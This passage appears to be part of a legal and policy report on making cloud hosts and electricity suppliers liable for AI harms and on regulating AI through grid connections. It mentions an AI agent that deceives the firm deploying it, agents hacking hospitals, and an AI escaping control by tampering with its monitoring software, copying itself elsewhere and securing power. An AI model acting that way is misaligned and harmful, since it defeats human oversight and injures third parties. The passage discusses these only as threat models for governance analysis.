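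Customers who cause no harm would pay for this too. Suppose a liable provider thinks that each customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing the $10 billion harm. Its expected bill is $950,000 per customer per year. A developer that spends $46 million on chips could absorb a surcharge of that amount, but a startup that spends $500,000 would see its costs nearly triple. The provider could charge safer startups less only if it could tell which ones were safer.

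A utility meets the first two conditions about as well as a cloud company does, since it sells electricity by the kilowatt-hour and has no commercial reason to care how the electricity is used. It fails the other two because it cannot cut off one tenant alone or see what any tenant's machines are doing. A cloud company at least knows whose account it is closing, so there is little reason to make the utility the gatekeeper.

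### Negligence

Kraakman's conditions are advice for lawmakers. A victim who sues today must rely on existing claims in tort law (the law of civil wrongs), the most general of which is negligence. The victim must prove that the provider owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind.

To decide how much care is reasonable, US courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

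*B < P × L*

Here *B* is the burden (cost) of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is its probability. If the precaution only reduces the risk, *P* is the reduction in probability. The table applies the formula to a possible loss of $1 billion, with invented figures for everything else.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Fall in the yearly chance of the loss | Expected harm averted | Negligent to omit it? |
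|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provider employs staff who can act on a credible warning within an hour | $3 million | 1 percentage point | $10 million | Yes |
| A provider inspects every customer's work | $200 million | 0.5 points | $5 million | No |
| A utility studies data centers' demand for signs of dangerous AI | $2 million | 0.01 points | $0.1 million | No |

Whether a provider is negligent depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss were $100 billion, inspecting every customer's work would avert $500 million of expected harm a year, and a provider would be negligent not to do it. But there are no reliable estimates of how likely such a disaster is or how much inspection would help, so a jury would have to guess at the numbers that decide the case. A provider that ignores a specific, credible warning has a weaker defense, because responding to warnings costs much less than inspecting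 every customer's work.

The victim must first establish that the provider owed them a duty. US courts do not generally make one party responsible for controlling another without a special relationship, such as that of employer and employee. A law requiring know-your-customer checks could help set the standard of care, but courts usually give a breach much weight only if legislators meant the law to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The November 2026 export rule is about Chinese access to American chips, so it would be of little use to an Ohio hospital hacked by an American company's AI agent.

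Causation is hard to prove because customers can often switch providers, which also makes providers unreliable gatekeepers. If the customer could have moved the agent to a rival's machines that afternoon, the provider will argue that closing the account would have changed nothing. The hospital has a better case if the delay itself did the damage, for example if the provider ignored a warning on Monday and the agent deleted the records on Tuesday. Many US courts also refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and much of the harm from hacking is financial. A hospital that overcame these obstacles might collect a great deal, since some states let a court make a solvent defendant pay the share that an insolvent one cannot.

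Negligent entrustment is a narrower claim, familiar from cases of lending a car to a drunk friend. The victim must prove that the owner handed something over, knew or had reason to know that this particular borrower was likely to misuse it, and thereby caused the harm. In one respect, a cloud company looks more at fault than the car owner, because it can take its machines back at any moment, while the car owner loses control once the friend drives off. But courts developed the claim for physical objects, and a rented chip never leaves the provider's building. A colocation operator does not even own the machines. The most promising case would probably be one in which a provider renewed a customer's contract knowing that the customer's AI agent had already broken into somebody's network.

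### Aiding and abetting

A company that knowingly helps someone commit a wrong can be liable for the wrong itself. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2023, the family of a man killed in an Islamic State (ISIS) attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their services to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to stop it.

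The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. A plaintiff alleging aiding and abetting must show that the person who received help committed a wrongful act, that the defendant was generally aware of its part in wrongdoing, and that it knowingly gave substantial assistance. The family's complaint met the first two requirements but not the third. The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, requiring stronger proof of a guilty state of mind when the help was slighter. ISIS had used the platforms on the same terms as a billion other people. Justice Thomas, who wrote the opinion, compared the companies to phone companies, which nobody would normally accuse of abetting drug deals made over their lines.

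The family had also failed to identify any duty to cut off customers found to be using the service illegally. Thomas left open whether such a duty might exist in other situations, and noted that when legislatures wanted a duty to remove content, they had apparently created it by statute. Even if the companies had such a duty, he wrote, their distant inaction would not have been substantial assistance.

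Remote help can still be enough for liability when it is deliberate and regular. Thomas contrasted the platforms with Linda Hamilton, the defendant in an older case, who had turned a burglar's stolen goods into usable money. She was liable for a killing he committed during a burglary, though she was not there. A cloud company's relationship with a leading AI developer lies somewhere between these examples. The provider may have negotiated the contract and built a cluster for that developer alone, which is much more than Twitter did for ISIS. To be liable, it would still have to know about the wrong it was helping with.

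An aiding-and-abetting claim over an AI system that escapes its owner's control has a further problem, because there may be no wrongdoer to assist. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical, the agent deceives the firm that deployed it. That firm may have been careless, but it is hard to see how a cloud company could knowingly assist carelessness that neither of them noticed. Aiding and abetting fits much better when a customer sets out to hack people with AI.

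*Cox* made claims against providers harder still, at least in copyright. Music companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices about subscribers' internet addresses used to share music illegally. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion because Cox kept serving accounts it knew had been used this way. An appeals court threw out the sum but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Cox. Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026) points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability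 in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly abandoned a test appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which knowledge and a material contribution were enough.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule too narrow. She would have let courts infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. For example, someone who gives a gun to a person he is certain will shoot somebody can be liable even if he does not want anyone shot. General knowledge would not be enough for her. She cited a 2025 case in which Mexico lost its suit against American gun manufacturers even though they knew that some illegal sales were taking place. She objected, however, that under the new rule an internet company could safely sell a connection to a man who explains that his last provider cut him off for piracy.

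The table gives one interpretation of how this would affect a company that hosts AI systems. The last column applies if courts extend the rule in *Cox* beyond copyright.

| What the host knows or does | Under the reasoning in *Taamneh* | If the rule in *Cox* applied |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that some of its many customers use AI for hacking | Not liable | Not liable |
| Receives repeated notices about one account and leaves it open | Probably not liable, unless it gave that customer special help | Not liable |
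| Confirms that a particular customer is hacking hospitals and keeps serving it | Uncertain | Not liable, though Sotomayor's approach might make it so |
| Advertises its servers as a good place to hack from | Probably liable | Liable |

It is far from certain that courts will extend *Cox*. The law professor Laura Heymann approves of the result but complains in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should’ve Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) that the opinion leaves unclear whether the rule covers goods or other kinds of service providers. *Taamneh* interprets a federal anti-terrorism law, although the justices drew on general principles of tort law to do so. State judges would hear many of the AI claims and could interpret their own law differently. Neither decision was about negligence, so a victim who can establish a duty of care may still have a case.

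Basing liability on knowledge can also discourage companies from looking. Zittrain describes two defamation cases over material that users had posted on early online services. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe because the court believed, wrongly, that the service could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it did screen its message boards. Congress soon overrode the Prodigy decision, but a cloud company could end up in Prodigy's position if it investigated its customers while its competitors did not. This is one reason to combine liability with a duty to check, or with a safe harbor for companies that do. *Cox* removes the penalty for knowing, along with much of the legal pressure to act on that knowledge.

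### Product liability

In a product liability case, the victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not what the provider knew. American courts would probably regard renting out computers as a service, which would put it outside these rules. European law is less clear, because the EU has rewritten its rules with digital products in mind. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive entered into force in December 2024 and gave member states until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products, including software, placed on the market after that date.

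The European Union's definition of a component includes a "related service" as well as physical and intangible parts, so a company that hosts an AI system could be liable as a component manufacturer if hosting is a related service. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which gives the reasons for the original 2022 proposal, describes a related service as one that the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Hosting seems to fit this description, since a chatbot cannot answer anyone without servers. It also fits the law firm Freshfields' view that the defining feature of a digital service is the continuous or regular transmission of data. Freshfields adds that the connection must be within the control of the product's manufacturer, but that the manufacturer's consent is enough. A developer that rents servers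 to run its own model has clearly consented.

The opposing argument is also good. According to the 2022 reasons, the directive should not apply to services as such, but it covers related services because they affect a product's safety as much as its physical parts do. Wrong traffic data can send a driver the wrong way down a street, but a server that works properly has no such influence on what a chatbot tells its users. The directive is too new for courts to have settled the question.

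Even if hosting counts, the directive offers much less than supporters of provider liability want. The manufacturer of a component is liable only when its own component is defective. Suppose an AI system monitors patients at home and a server failure stops it from raising an alarm. The defect may well lie in the hosting, and the host might have to pay. But if the servers correctly run a model that gives a patient lethal advice, the defect is in the model. The host would therefore pay for its own failures but not for the insolvent developer's. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help the hospital with the lost records either.

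### Claims against electricity suppliers

The 2022 reasons for the directive also state that electricity is a product. A supplier can therefore be liable without fault if its electricity is defective, as when a surge burns out a family's appliances. But the electricity that powers an AI agent's attack on a hospital is not defective, and may be the same electricity the hospital uses.

That leaves claims based on fault, which are much harder to make against an electricity supplier than against a cloud company. Heymann observes in Bloomberg Government that the music companies' argument against Cox would apply equally well to the electric company, since it also makes infringement possible. But the electric company is further from the wrong, because it has only a meter reading, whereas Cox received notices that named particular internet addresses. A court could hardly find from a meter reading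 that the utility should have foreseen the harm, let alone that it meant to assist. A warning from the police would give the utility some knowledge, but it would have to weigh that against its duty to serve and the interests of every other tenant.

The victim would also have to prove that withholding the electricity would have prevented the harm. The site might have switched to its own generators, or the agent might already have had a copy running in another state. A claim against a power plant is even weaker, because electricity from many plants mixes on the grid and nobody can tell which plant's electricity ran the agent.

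A company that builds an off-grid gas plant solely to power another company's AI campus is more exposed to liability than an ordinary utility. The plant's owner knows exactly who its customer is, and closing the fuel valve may well stop the machines. A victim would therefore have a better argument on causation, but would still need to show that the owner had some reason to suspect what the AI system was doing.

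## The case for keeping infrastructure neutral

A utility that had to pay for harm its customers caused would want to choose its customers, and American law has limited utilities' freedom to do that for more than a century. Defenders of neutral infrastructure want to keep that limit and apply a similar one to companies that rent out computing power. They would leave responsibility for the misuse of an AI system with the companies that build and deploy it, which can usually stop one user without cutting off the rest.

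Civil-liberties groups, legal scholars and some infrastructure companies hold versions of this view, though most of them developed it for websites and social media. Applying it to AI requires further argument, because an AI agent can break into a hospital's network as well as publish content people object to.

### The duty to serve

A common carrier is a business, such as a railroad, that offers its service to the public and therefore must accept any customer on reasonable terms. Judges imposed a similar duty on innkeepers, whose guests often had nowhere else to go, and by the 1880s American courts were applying it to telephone companies. An electric utility today usually has a local monopoly. It publishes its prices and conditions in a tariff approved by regulators, and it cannot turn away an eligible customer because it dislikes the customer's business.

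The duty has always had exceptions. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* traces them from inns, which could refuse thieves, to modern utilities. In 1909, Iowa's highest court let a telephone company drop a man who kept interrupting his neighbors' calls on a shared line. The court considered it relevant that the company had warned him first.

Illegal use is a reason to end service, but suspicion of it is not enough. In 1940, a federal court in Ohio wrote that Western Union had to stop serving a customer who sent illegal gambling information over its wires. In 1945, a New York court held that a telephone company could not refuse a customer on mere suspicion, or for crimes that had nothing to do with the telephone.

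Congress later set a procedure for cutting off phone lines used for illegal gambling. Once a law-enforcement agency tells a phone company that a customer is using a line this way, the company must give the customer reasonable notice and then end the service. The statute protects the company from damages for complying, and the customer can challenge the cutoff in court. Defenders of neutrality could accept much the same arrangement for AI, because the police make the accusation and a judge can review it.

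Electric utilities mostly disconnect customers for not paying, and even then must follow rules on notice and timing. In Massachusetts, they may not cut off residential heating between November 15 and March 15. A utility can also refuse a customer who rejects its reasonable conditions of service. Utilities much less often disconnect customers for what they do with the power, although Los Angeles authorized its city-owned utility to cut off illegal marijuana shops, and some governments have restricted electricity for cryptocurrency mining. City officials could tell the Los Angeles utility which shops were illegal, but no comparable list of illegal AI systems exists.

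### What a utility risks

The tariff that requires a utility to serve customers usually also limits its liability when service fails. Regulators commonly approve clauses that exclude damages for ordinary negligence but leave the utility liable for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The usual justification is that a utility required to serve everyone at a regulated price cannot charge more to customers who might lose a lot in a blackout.

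In 1999 the Texas Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a supermarket that sought compensation for losses from power interruptions. New York's highest court protected Con Edison in 1985 without relying on a clause. A jury had found the utility grossly negligent in the 1977 blackout, but the court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on a dark basement staircase. His landlord was the customer for the electricity there, and the court feared that liability to everyone in the city would have no sensible limit. A hospital hacked by an AI agent would have a weaker claim than that tenant, because it would be complaining that the utility kept supplying electricity to somebody else.

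Wrongly disconnecting a customer is legally riskier for a utility than continuing to supply one. Regulators can order the utility to restore service and may fine it, and the customer may sue. A clause that excludes liability for ordinary negligence may not cover a deliberate disconnection. City-owned utilities also have constitutional obligations. In 1978 the US Supreme Court required one in Memphis to give customers notice and a chance to dispute a bill before cutting off their service.

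At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, wrongly disconnecting a cluster of 32,000 chips would cost about $1.5 million a day in lost rent, and other tenants at the site would lose money too. A utility that acted on its own suspicion would risk causing these losses with almost nothing to gain, so it would very likely wait for an official order.

### Safe harbors for internet hosts

Cloud companies have no general duty to serve, but several statutes shield internet companies from liability for what their customers do. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith, so a host can usually keep or delete a post without much legal risk. Section 230 does not affect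 federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

Copyright has its own safe harbor, Section 512 of the US Copyright Act. A host owes no damages for infringing files stored by a user if it removes them promptly after a valid notice, has a policy of dropping repeat infringers, and meets some further conditions. The EU's Digital Services Act covers illegal material more generally, and shields a host that does not know about the material or that acts quickly once it does. EU governments may not make hosts monitor everything they store, though courts can order them to stop a particular infringement. A host that restricts a customer's content must normally give reasons.

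Legislators wrote these rules for information that people store or send. A model's weights are a file, so storing them for a customer fits the rules fairly well. The preamble to the Digital Services Act gives cloud computing as an example of hosting. Running the model is harder to classify, because the host's chips produce text that the customer never uploaded, and an agent may act on other people's computers. The table shows how the rules would likely apply to a company that only rents out the machines.

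| Safe harbor | Claim against the host | Would it protect the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | A customer's chatbot defamed someone | Probably |
| Section 230 | A customer's AI agent hacked a hospital | Probably not |
| Section 512 | A customer's stored files infringe copyright | Yes, if the host meets the conditions |
| Section 512 | A customer's model produces infringing copies | Unclear |
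| Digital Services Act | The host stored illegal material for a customer | Yes, until the host knows and fails to act |
| Digital Services Act | A customer's model produced illegal text or attacked a network | Unclear for the text, doubtful for the attack |

At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated text, because an AI that writes something new does more than pass on other people's information. That reading threatens the developer more than the host. The host needs to show that somebody else provided the text, which is true if the developer is responsible for it. A cloud company that supplies the model as well as the machines would have a harder time showing this.

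Section 230 is much less useful to a compute host when an AI agent hacks a hospital. The hospital's complaint is that the host kept renting machines to an attacker, and a court can decide that claim without treating the host as a publisher. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a user was driving, because they were challenging the app's design, not anything a user had posted. Defenders of neutral compute who want hosts protected from hacking claims would probably need a new statute.

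### Why leave the judgment to others

More than 50 civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, have signed Protect the Stack's *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content*. The "stack" is the chain of services a website needs to stay online, from its internet connection to its payment processor. One of their objections is that action low in the stack is too blunt. Twitter can block one tweet, but a cloud company can only cut off the whole site or account. Suppose an AI company has 200,000 users, 20 of whom use its model to write malicious software. The AI company can ban those 20, but its host could stop them only by cutting off all 200,000.

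A cloud company can act somewhat more selectively than this suggests. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reserves the right in its customer agreement to suspend "any portion" of its services, so it could presumably stop one cluster and leave a customer's stored data alone. It still could not single out the 20 users. A utility would have even less control, since it could not single out the cluster.

Protect the Stack also argues that people who lose a service this way rarely get notice or an appeal. The 199,980 users have no contract with the host and may not know which company it is. American courts faced a similar problem in 1897, when the postmaster general stopped all mail to an investment company accused of running an illegal lottery. According to Sitaraman, a federal court agreed that the government could exclude fraudulent mail, but held that it could not completely cut off T. B. Hoover,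 a company officer, from the mail without due process. The Constitution does not impose this duty on a private host, so a customer's procedural rights come mostly from its contract.

Infrastructure companies also have trouble judging what their customers do. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that these companies struggle to write content rules that meet human-rights standards and to monitor customers' compliance. The difficulty is at least as great with AI. A security firm hired to test a hospital's defenses may produce the same network traffic as a criminal. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, questioned whether the information providers would collect under the customer-check rule then under discussion would be enough for the US government to judge the risks. Still, the largest cloud companies build AI models themselves, so their promises of confidentiality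 are a bigger obstacle for them than a lack of expertise.

Some scholars worry more about the power of private companies. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Economic Power Being Leveraged to Control Political Discourse*, the law professor Eugene Volokh raises this concern about social media companies' power over political debate. In AEI's *Should Platforms Be Treated as Common Carriers*, the law professor Richard Epstein writes that common carriers usually cannot discriminate without just cause, and that this principle can apply to speech as well as prices.

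With AI, the danger is as much commercial as political. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to Allison and Triolo. A startup may have to rent chips from a company that sells a rival model, and that company could drop the startup on the pretext of safety. Antitrust law offers some protection. In 1973 the US Supreme Court ruled against Otter Tail, a power company that had refused to carry electricity for towns setting up their own utilities. Allison and Triolo also expected foreign governments to worry that Washington could order American cloud companies to cut off AI companies in their countries. Any system that made cloud companies into enforcers would raise the same worry, since whoever controls the companies could use them for other purposes. Protect the Stack reports that authoritarian governments sent Cloudflare,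 which shields websites from attack, many more requests to drop human-rights groups after it dropped a neo-Nazi site.

Supporters of neutrality disagree about which services it should cover. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, wants broadband and telephone companies to carry all lawful traffic but does not want the same rule for social media. EFF would reserve the word "infrastructure" for services that a site needs to stay online, and accepts that this may depend on the customer's resources. By that test, a company that can rent its few dozen chips elsewhere has a weak claim to neutral treatment, while a developer that needs 32,000 connected chips has a much stronger one. But advocates of compute oversight focus on the same developer. Because it lacks alternatives, its provider can control its access to compute effectively, which also makes the provider's power dangerous.

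### Amazon and Parler

The best-known test of cloud neutrality involved Parler, a social network popular with conservatives that had about 15 million accounts and ran on AWS. On January 9, 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend all services at the end of the following day. It said Parler was a risk to public safety and had no effective process for dealing with posts that incited violence. Parler went offline on the night of January 10 and sued the next morning, asking for an order to restore its service while the case continued.

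The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) rejected Parler's request to make Amazon Web Services (AWS) restore its hosting. Parler claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter against a competitor, but it had no evidence of an agreement, and AWS did not host Twitter's main service. Parler also claimed that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach, but the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend service, which it had whenever Parler was in breach. Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules, and it acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. Judge Rothstein rejected any suggestion that the public interest favored making AWS host such content.

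This was an early ruling on whether Parler was likely to win, not a final judgment. It did not address whether AWS had a duty to serve, because Parler never claimed that AWS was a common carrier. Parler also made no free-speech claim, since the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies.

Defenders of neutrality see the Parler case as evidence of how much power a host has. AWS took down a network with millions of lawful users on about a day's notice, under a policy that banned content it found "otherwise objectionable." Fewer than 1 in 500 accounts had written any of the 26,000 posts, even if each post came from a different account. Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores at about the same time, so the company had fewer alternatives when it lost its hosting.

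Sitaraman's reading is more favorable to Amazon. AWS had published rules, warned Parler about examples of incitement, and acted when Parler did not remove them, which is close to what courts expected of telephone companies. AWS said it had raised its concerns repeatedly over several weeks, but Parler said it was first told it was in material breach only hours before the cutoff.

Parler survived the cutoff, which weakens both sides' arguments a little. Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*, reported that Parler had a bare-bones web presence through a Russian-owned service. In February it returned with a smaller American host. The cutoff silenced Parler for about five weeks, and its main effect after that was a change of host.

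### What cloud companies already do

Neutrality is hard to defend for cloud companies because they do not practice it. They can choose their customers, and their standard contracts let them drop customers for many reasons. AWS has narrowed some of its terms since it removed Parler.

| | Terms that AWS applied to Parler | Standard AWS terms in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Illegal, harmful or offensive uses, including "otherwise objectionable" content | Illegal or fraudulent uses, violating others' rights, promoting violence or other serious harm, child abuse, attacks on computers or networks, and spam |
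| Immediate suspension | For any breach, among other reasons | For a material breach, a security risk to anyone, or possible legal liability, among other reasons |
| Immediate termination for breach | Whenever AWS could suspend service | If the customer cannot fix the problem, or has not fixed it after 30 days' suspension |

The agreement now gives customers more protection against termination, but suspension still takes them offline. A version dated August 14, 2026, recorded by the contract tracker ConductAtlas, still lets AWS suspend a customer for a material breach. AWS can also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities," which seems to include requests that have no legal force. If AWS cuts off a customer wrongly, its liability is generally limited to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months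 and excludes lost profits. A startup that pays AWS $500,000 a year for chips could lose its business and recover at most $500,000. Large AI developers negotiate their own contracts, which may be quite different.

Under its service terms, AWS notifies a customer of prohibited content and gives them two business days to remove it before AWS may disable it. Two days would be reasonable for a disputed web page, but an AI agent could break into many networks in that time. AWS would presumably use its separate power of immediate suspension instead.

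The AWS acceptable-use policy does not mention AI, but its ban on attacking computers and networks is broad enough to cover hacking by an AI agent. AWS's responsible AI policy also forbids intentional disinformation, attempts to get around safety filters, and weapons that kill without human authorization. Customers who use AI for decisions about people's health, safety or rights must assess the risks and provide suitable human oversight. This policy applies to AI services that AWS provides, including other companies' models. It does not seem to cover a customer that runs its own model on ordinary rented servers.

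AWS also monitors the models it offers as a service. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes software that checks users' requests and the models' answers for harmful content, without human review. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes a process for detecting misuse of Google's generative AI services. A July 2025 version of the Google Cloud acceptable-use policy, since replaced, banned illegal activity and violations of other people's rights across its cloud services. In September 2025 Microsoft enforced its terms against a government customer, disabling some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's data.

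Even companies that argue for neutrality find it hard to maintain. In August 2022 Cloudflare said in a statement quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that voluntarily withdrawing protection against cyberattacks was the wrong approach. A few days later the company blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, citing an immediate threat to human life.

A defender of neutrality can reply that these practices are the problem, and that legislators or courts should impose a duty to serve on cloud companies. Scholars disagree about whether existing law already supports such a duty. The law professor Christopher Yoo, quoted in *Contemporary First Amendment Protections*, thinks the important question is whether a company makes individual business and editorial judgments about what it carries. A cloud company that enforces a detailed policy arguably does. Sitaraman replies that railroads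 and telegraph companies also had terms of service, which did not free them from the duty to serve.

Small customers would have a better claim than developers that want a cluster built for them. Anyone with a valid email address and a means of payment can normally open an AWS account, so AWS resembles an inn that is open to everyone. In the *Express Cases* of the 1880s, the US Supreme Court held that railroads did not have to carry express delivery companies, because those companies needed special accommodation. A court could likewise hold that a cloud company does not have to build a cluster of 32,000 connected chips for a developer.

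Common carriage might not reduce a cloud company's liability either. Sitaraman notes that carriers had to protect their customers as well as serve them, and that courts have found some negligent for failing to exclude people who might foreseeably injure others. He argues that the same principle could give technology companies a duty to remove dangerous users, an issue the Supreme Court left open in *Taamneh*. If an AI company persuaded a court to treat its cloud host as a common carrier, the ruling might protect the company from being cut off arbitrarily. It might also help a hospital hacked using the company's AI to argue that the host should have cut the company off sooner.

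## The case for regulating AI through its electricity supply

Utilities have to serve every eligible customer, but they do not have to connect everyone at once or on the same terms. Governments already use connection rules to protect the grid, hold down bills and promote renewable energy. Supporters of regulation through the electricity supply want to add AI safety to those purposes. They see electricity as one more layer of protection alongside rules for developers, chips and cloud companies, not as an off switch for AI. They concede that it would be of little use against systems that are small, cheap, hidden or abroad.

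The argument starts with how hard it is to build a very large AI site unnoticed. The site needs land, cooling, transformers, a substation and usually a grid connection, and its owner has to apply to several authorities for them. This can take years, and CSIS found waits of up to seven years for power in northern Virginia. Officials therefore have time to ask questions before the site runs its first model. A substation is also much harder to move than a model's weights, which can be sent across the world in an afternoon.

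Electrical controls may also fail for different reasons than software controls. If an AI system tampers with the software that monitors it, a technician can still open a breaker by hand. Suppose software controls would fail in 10 percent of emergencies and a power cut in 60 percent. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail in only 6 percent. But if the power cut failed every time the software controls did, perhaps because the AI system had already copied itself elsewhere, it would add no protection. Supporters claim only that the failures would be partly independent.

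Supporters also argue that physical controls could delay an AI system trying to escape human control. Besides defeating software safeguards, the system would have to secure electricity, fuel and the cooperation of staff, and people might notice the preparations. This argument is speculative, and such a system might move to smaller sites where nobody asks about electricity use.

### Asking what the electricity is for

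A utility normally wants to know how many megawatts a customer needs and when. Under the proposal, anyone who wanted a very large connection would also have to declare who owned the site, who its main customers were, and whether the site would be used to train advanced models or to run them. The applicant would also describe its backup power and emergency shutdown procedure.

Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's public electricity utility, already sets special terms for one kind of computing. The terms in its *Québec's blockchain industry* apply to anyone who devotes at least 50 kilowatts of equipment to blockchain calculations, which keep the records of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Customers must declare this use before applying, pay the whole cost of the connection, and pay 18.078 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour. They must also let the utility limit them, on two hours' notice,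 to 5 percent of their highest demand in the previous 12 months, for up to 300 hours a year, or about 3 percent of the time.

Larger projects also need the provincial government's approval. Hydro-Québec puts the threshold at 5 megawatts in its account of a 2023 law, but at 50 kilowatts in its instructions for signing up to the rate.

These rules define a class of customer by what its computers calculate, and supporters of regulating AI through its electricity supply want to copy that feature. The rules were meant to protect the grid. Mondaq's *Hydro-Québec's new framework for digital currency miners* explains that by 2018 Hydro-Québec had received requests for more than 18,000 megawatts of new service and could not serve them in order of arrival without endangering its network.

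A customer's declaration about AI use would be harder to check than one about Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin miners mostly use chips that can do nothing else, so an inspector can recognize a mine by its equipment. Hydro-Québec can apply different connection costs if it discovers within five years that a customer concealed blockchain use. But the same Nvidia chips can train a model, run one or simulate the weather, so an inspector would need evidence from inside the machines to discover that a customer had lied about AI training.

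Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026) proposes charging data centers above 5 megawatts an average of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, about double what large customers pay now. The same rate would apply to a bank's servers and an AI developer's, because the aim is to recover costs.

### Conditions on new connections

Supporters would next make an applicant's grid connection depend on its answers. An applicant that could not prove who its customers were, or show that its shutdown procedure worked, might wait longer, get less power or pay more.

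Ireland and Singapore already attach public conditions to data center power. *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*, by the technology analysts theCUBE Research, reports that the Irish regulator decided in December 2025 that a new data center must provide generation or storage equal to its maximum demand from the grid, and offer it to the wholesale market. At least 80 percent of the data center's annual electricity must come from newly built Irish renewables. Singapore imposed a moratorium in 2019 and has since released capacity in batches, including 300 megawatts for general use and 200 megawatts for operators that use green energy. Both governments wanted to fit data centers into a small electricity system, and neither country's conditions depend on what the AI models can do.

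Energy policy can work against the proposal to regulate AI through its electricity supply. In Ireland, a 45-megawatt data center must arrange 45 megawatts of generation or storage, which helps in a winter shortage. But if the equipment is on site, the operator may be able to keep its computers running after the grid supply stops, which could hinder the response to an AI emergency.

PJM proposed a different condition in August 2026, when it asked the federal energy regulator to let it interrupt power to new customers of 50 megawatts or more that have not secured their own generation by June 2027. PJM would cut off these customers before calling on the customers it pays to reduce demand.

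Developers may agree to a lot in return for quicker power. A Duke University study, cited by theCUBE Research, estimated that the largest US grid areas could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers accepted power cuts, most of them partial, for about 85 hours a year. A government could therefore offer a faster connection to a site that discloses more than the minimum, instead of threatening a refusal. This would reduce the incentive to avoid the grid altogether.

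### Slowing construction

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state regulators and ERCOT to audit all data centers seeking a grid connection before any more could move forward. ERCOT paused its first group study of large customers and stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. At the time, companies had asked ERCOT to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers. ERCOT's record demand is about 91 gigawatts. The head of the state utility commission acknowledged in June that many of the proposed projects will never be built.

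Abbott acted for a reason unrelated to AI safety. In a letter published by the Office of the Texas Governor (2026), he complained that some data centers had not complied with a survey of their water and power use. The audit covered water and power use, tax breaks, noise, traffic and ownership. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order covered AI, cryptocurrency mining and cloud storage alike.

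The audit is nevertheless fairly good evidence for the disclosure proposal. With their connections at stake, developers answered for 95 percent of the projects, though the survey had more than 250 questions. They were much less willing to make their answers public. ERCOT asked for permission to publish the individual answers from more than 400 projects, and by December 3 only six had indicated they were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Some worried about revealing their exact locations. An AI safety survey would ask for more sensitive information, such as the names of customers, so it would probably have to be confidential.

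Pauses can also be expensive. Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026) reports a warning from the energy research firm BNEF that the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion. The Texas pause also had large gaps. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three kinds of site that the pause did not cover: those under construction with an approved connection, those outside ERCOT's territory, and those that generate their own power and need no connection.

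A separate pause on environmental permits for data centers ran from September to mid-November. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by November 28 that the grid pause had ended too. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, Abbott had by then lost his reelection bid to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws.

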